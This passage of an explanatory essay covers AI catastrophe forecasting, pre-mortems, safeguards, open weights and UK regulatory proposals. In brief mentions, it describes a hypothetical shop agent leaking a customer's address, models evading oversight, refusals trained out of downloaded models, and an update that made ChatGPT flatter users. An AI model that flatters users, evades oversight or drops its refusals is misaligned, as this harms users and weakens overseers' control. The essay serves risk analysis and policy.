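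Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In late 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Attacks may well have increased, but victims may also have become quicker to suspect AI and more willing to report it after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into companies.

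### Writing the disaster first

A database contains only events that have already happened. Carpenter and colleagues use Nassim Taleb's term, the *Lucretius problem*, for the habit of treating the worst past event as the worst possible one. They propose systematically inventing disaster scenarios and having other people quantify them.

One approach starts from the detailed fictional scenarios that insurers already use to estimate losses. The US government's terrorism insurance programme, for example, has asked insurers to estimate what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material in Atlanta on a particular morning. No such attack has happened, but the detail lets an insurer work out which of its customers it would have to pay.

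Carpenter and colleagues want to turn this into a repeated process for AI:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, with actors, actions and a sequence of events.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the event is in a given period, and how large the losses would be.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for the kinds of event that have really occurred.
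4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates, publishes the result with the story, and starts on another.

The shop could write a small scenario in which a manufacturer recalls a heater because it can catch fire. Two hundred buyers write in, and the shop's AI agent refunds each of them without telling them to destroy the heater. One buyer gives his to a charity shop. A student buys it there, and it sets fire to her room.

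The student never dealt with the shop, and she is not on its list of affected parties. The agent could have prevented the fire by telling every buyer to cut off the plug. Carpenter and colleagues want stories to include a point where a different action would have prevented the harm, because it shows where somebody could intervene.

Next come the numbers. In the simplest version of their model, catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each causes an average loss ξ. The expected loss per year is λ × ξ. If the underwriters expect the heater fire once in 500 years, at a cost of £400,000, that is:

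0.002 × £400,000 = £800 a year

An analyst who does no organised speculation would still think of some possible disasters. If she accounts for a share π of the imagined risk, she underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If the expected loss from all the shop's imagined disasters (λ × ξ) is £10,000 a year and π is 0.3, she leaves out £7,000 a year.

That shortfall is measured against the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. If the stories are too gloomy and the underwriters believe them, the analyst who ignored the stories may be closer to the real figure. This is the main reason for keeping the writers and underwriters apart, because a writer who has spent a month on a catastrophe may find it increasingly convincing, while a sceptical underwriter can still give it a probability near zero.

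Keeping them apart doesn't solve everything. Underwriters can compare their estimate of a flood's cost with a later flood, but they have no such check for an event that never happens. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero, which is optimistic because people who have all read the same news may err in the same direction. They acknowledge that storytellers will favour dramatic events and ones that resemble past events, and they recommend varied teams. They also warn that attackers could learn from published stories, and that a misaligned AI might choose something humans had not yet imagined. Keeping some stories secret would help, but fewer would then reach people who could act on them.

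The method deliberately covers only sudden losses, so it would miss slow harm such as the 20,000 wrongful refusals spread over 5,000 shops. Some events also remain that nobody imagines. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that people who speculate for a living may underestimate these events because they have worked so hard on the rest.

The paper on dark speculation contains a mathematical model but no trial. According to the paper, the best way to show that the process has little value would be to carry it out. In a fair test, one group would write stories while another spent the same number of hours on ordinary brainstorming. Both would seal their lists of hazards, and a third group would compare the lists with the incidents of the next two years. Until somebody runs such a test, the case for dark speculation rests on its logic and on the insurers' precedent, which shows that people can do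 the exercise but not that it finds more hazards.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a *pre-mortem*, people assume that a plan has already failed and work out why. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published one in October 2026 about a major terrorist attack carried out with the help of AI. They counted an attack as major if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or caused more than $1 billion in damage. One of the researchers, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, describes the pre-mortem in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

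Casper thinks the type of harm and the type of model involved in such an attack are both fairly predictable. The harm is predictable because companies and government institutes already concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risks. The model will probably be either a poorly safeguarded one that its developer hosts or one that anyone can download.

The exercise therefore adds detail to familiar hazards more than it adds new ones. The researchers took their threshold from existing laws on frontier AI, so they also adopted the standard of seriousness in those laws. A pre-mortem of this kind does little to fix poor coverage, but it is useful for deciding which links to work on. The exercise also produced a checkable forecast. Casper said that downloadable models stay about six months behind the best hosted ones, and that one might match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by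 around Christmas.

### Safeguards that do not depend on the list

Some measures reduce harm from hazards nobody has named. The simplest is to give a system fewer permissions. If the shop lets the agent see only the delivery date, and only for orders from the last 60 days, the man cannot get the address from it however he words his request. This works even if whoever set the limit never imagined someone like him. But the agent can still do harm with the permissions it needs. For example, it must be able to send replies, and that is enough for it to give bad advice about bleach.

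*Staged release* limits how many people an unforeseen hazard can affect. The shop might give the agent 5 per cent of the mail for four weeks, or about 385 messages. If the agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 messages, the chance of even one such case in that time is about 4 per cent, so the trial will probably harm nobody but also reveal nothing. A trial without incidents is then weak evidence that the next stage will be safe. Some hazards also appear only at scale, as xAI found when large numbers of people made images that it had expected, in its assessment, from only a few.

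Monitoring can detect a problem even when nobody has worked out how it would arise. The shop could count the records the agent opens for each message and investigate any sudden rise. According to Casper, a developer that hosts its own model can monitor requests, answers, actions and users, and good monitors that cover all four miss very few harmful actions. That seems right for misuse that is recognizable. But the reply to the violent man looked like good service, with one record opened and one polite answer, so a monitor would catch it only if something else marked it as unusual.

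Incident reports come too late for the first victim but may protect later ones. If one shop reports the leak, the supplier can warn the other 4,999. This only works if someone notices the harm and connects it to the agent, which the woman could not do.

The *power to stop* a system works on any hazard, known or unknown, if somebody detects it in time and is willing to act. People become less willing as they come to depend on the system. After a year with the agent, the shop may no longer have enough employees to answer the mail by hand. The manager would then hesitate to switch the agent off on a suspicion, even though switching it off does the most good at that stage.

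Liability gives a company a reason to look for hazards that no regulator has listed, because it may have to pay for the harm they cause. This incentive weakens when victims are less likely to win in court. Suppose a flaw does £200,000 of harm, but only one victim in 20 can prove where the harm came from. The company can expect to pay £10,000. If the repair cost £15,000, the company would save money by leaving the flaw alone, even though the repair would prevent £200,000 of harm.

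Contracts can also make the wrong party liable. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of the British Parliament, argues in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. Those businesses are often less powerful and worse placed to spot risks. If the shop's contract makes it responsible for everything the agent writes, the supplier has less reason to investigate a fault that only the supplier could find.

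### When nobody can recall the model

Most of these safeguards depend on someone keeping control of the system. Once a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy on their own computers.

| Measure | While the developer hosts the model | After people have downloaded it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The developer can restrict tools and access | Whoever runs the copy decides |
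| Staged release | The developer can go back a stage | There is no earlier stage to go back to |
| Monitoring | The developer can see how people use it | The developer sees nothing |
| Incident reporting | A report can lead to a repair for everyone | A report can lead to a new version that nobody has to install |
| Power to stop | The developer can switch the model off | An order stops only further official downloads |
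| Liability | Victims know which company ran the model | The user may be untraceable, and damages do not recall copies |

Safeguards inside the model can also be removed. Casper says that someone who downloads a model can train away its refusals for at most a few thousand dollars, and that thousands of models altered this way are already online.

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study the model without asking permission, and they may well notice a hazard the developer missed. But they can then only warn people, because the developer can no longer correct the copies people already have.

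A developer could host a model for several months before publishing the weights, to learn from ordinary use while it can still withdraw the model. It would not learn what people do with the model after retraining it, so it would have to test altered versions itself.

National law has limited reach over models developed abroad. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, and that Chinese developers are increasingly publishing their models' weights. A British regulator could stop a British company from using such a model but could not stop its release.

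### Moving the check before release

A check tied to release comes too late when the harm starts in a test, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators has this gap. Its process for systemic risks covers models the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that come from a model getting around oversight.

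Feakins and colleagues define safety cases in terms of deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop. It defines development to include design, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards. OpenAI addressed this subject in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026).

A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release because the model keeps changing, so test results can be out of date within days. The case therefore has to rely more on the model's surroundings, such as what it can access, who is watching and how fast they can stop the run. It must also require new checks at set points, for example after a certain amount of further training. The model could still gain a dangerous ability between checks, and more frequent checks make the run slower and more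 expensive.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the law to cover this stage. It took its first evidence on 13 October, from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and then from four AI companies (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its findings, published on 18 November, identify ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of controls on training and internal use.

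Britain's AI Security Institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to test models. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the committee's proposal for a separate regulator with legal powers. The regulator could demand independent verification of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. Companies would have to report near misses as well as incidents. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

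The committee suggests both targeted rules for known risks and a general duty on developers to prevent harm. Only the general duty helps with hazards nobody has thought of, because it does not depend on a list. A company under such a duty could not defend itself just by showing that a hazard was missing from the official list. Courts would still have to decide how much searching for hazards is enough, and a company might respond with a very long list that nobody reads.

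The obligation to substantiate safety claims would apply to "designated high-risk systems". Deciding which systems to designate is itself a form of screening and can fail in the same ways. For example, the regulator may never review a research prototype that its developer considers harmless.

### Choosing an outside assessor

Nearly everyone in this debate wants outsiders to check AI companies' work. Burnham listed independent scrutiny among four guardrails he would like the G20 countries to agree on in 2027. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed auditing and independent evaluators in an essay in November 2026. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative...* reports that OpenAI has also called for independent assessments, along with rules for when development should slow or stop.

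The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes different proposals for third-party assessment: audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify specific claims, a single testing body, government approval before release, and assessors who work inside the companies. It warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, or protect companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

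Scope is the most important problem for finding missed hazards, because an assessor who checks only the company's claims won't look for hazards the company left off its list. Suppose the shop pays an assessor to check that the agent never refunds more than £100 without approval. The assessor tests this thoroughly and confirms it. The shop can now advertise an "independently assessed" agent, although nobody outside the shop has examined the order search.

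A law could require assessors to write their own list of hazards before they read the company's, and to publish which hazards they did not examine. They would need enough access to the company to do this well. An assessor who works there for a year will learn how its systems connect but may also come to share its assumptions, while one who visits for a week will understand less but keep more distance. It might be sensible to use both, and to make the visitor responsible for asking about anything the insider has stopped noticing.

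Payment creates a similar tension. A company that chooses and pays its own assessor can hire a different one next year if it dislikes the report, which puts pressure on the assessor. A regulator could remove that pressure by collecting the fee and assigning the assessor, but it may choose someone with the wrong expertise, such as an expert in medical software to examine a cyber model.

### Cost and delay

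Businesses worry that these measures will slow them down. In June 2026, a member of the House of Lords said that Britain fears holding back growth and points to the damage regulation has done to innovation in Europe (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But the speaker argued that regulation and growth are compatible, and asked whether the government would regulate AI during its development as well as its use.

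Outside assessment is difficult in practice because AI products never quite reach a final version. *AI & Human Rights*, a law firm's commentary (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026), raises this point about the human rights committee's proposal for a dedicated AI Act. If a supplier updates its model 20 times a year and each outside assessment takes three weeks, a year's assessments take 60 weeks. The Commons committee proposes reassessing only after "material" changes. That is workable, but somebody has to judge whether a change is material before anyone has assessed it. The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users probably would not have looked material to most people.

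Delay also harms the public. A model that finds security flaws can help defenders repair them, and those flaws stay unrepaired while defenders wait for it. How much delay is acceptable depends on the model, but the companies have shown that some is possible. In late 2026 Amodei said Anthropic would postpone the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety, as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports.

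The Commons committee argues that safeguards will pay for themselves, because people will not adopt technology they distrust. It calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The argument about trust is plausible, but this estimate does not show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

The cost of independent testing may also favour the largest companies. TechRadar points out that a firm with billions of dollars can absorb it much more easily than a small competitor can. OpenAI wants the rules to focus on the biggest developers, which would spare small firms the expense but leave unchecked any that built something dangerous with less money.

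The shop could not afford an outside assessment, but its supplier could, and one assessment of the model could serve 5,000 shops. The assessor would not know that this shop lets the agent search by name, so the supplier could attach conditions to the result, such as "valid only if the agent cannot open other people's orders". A shop that read the condition would learn about the hazard before its first customer wrote in.
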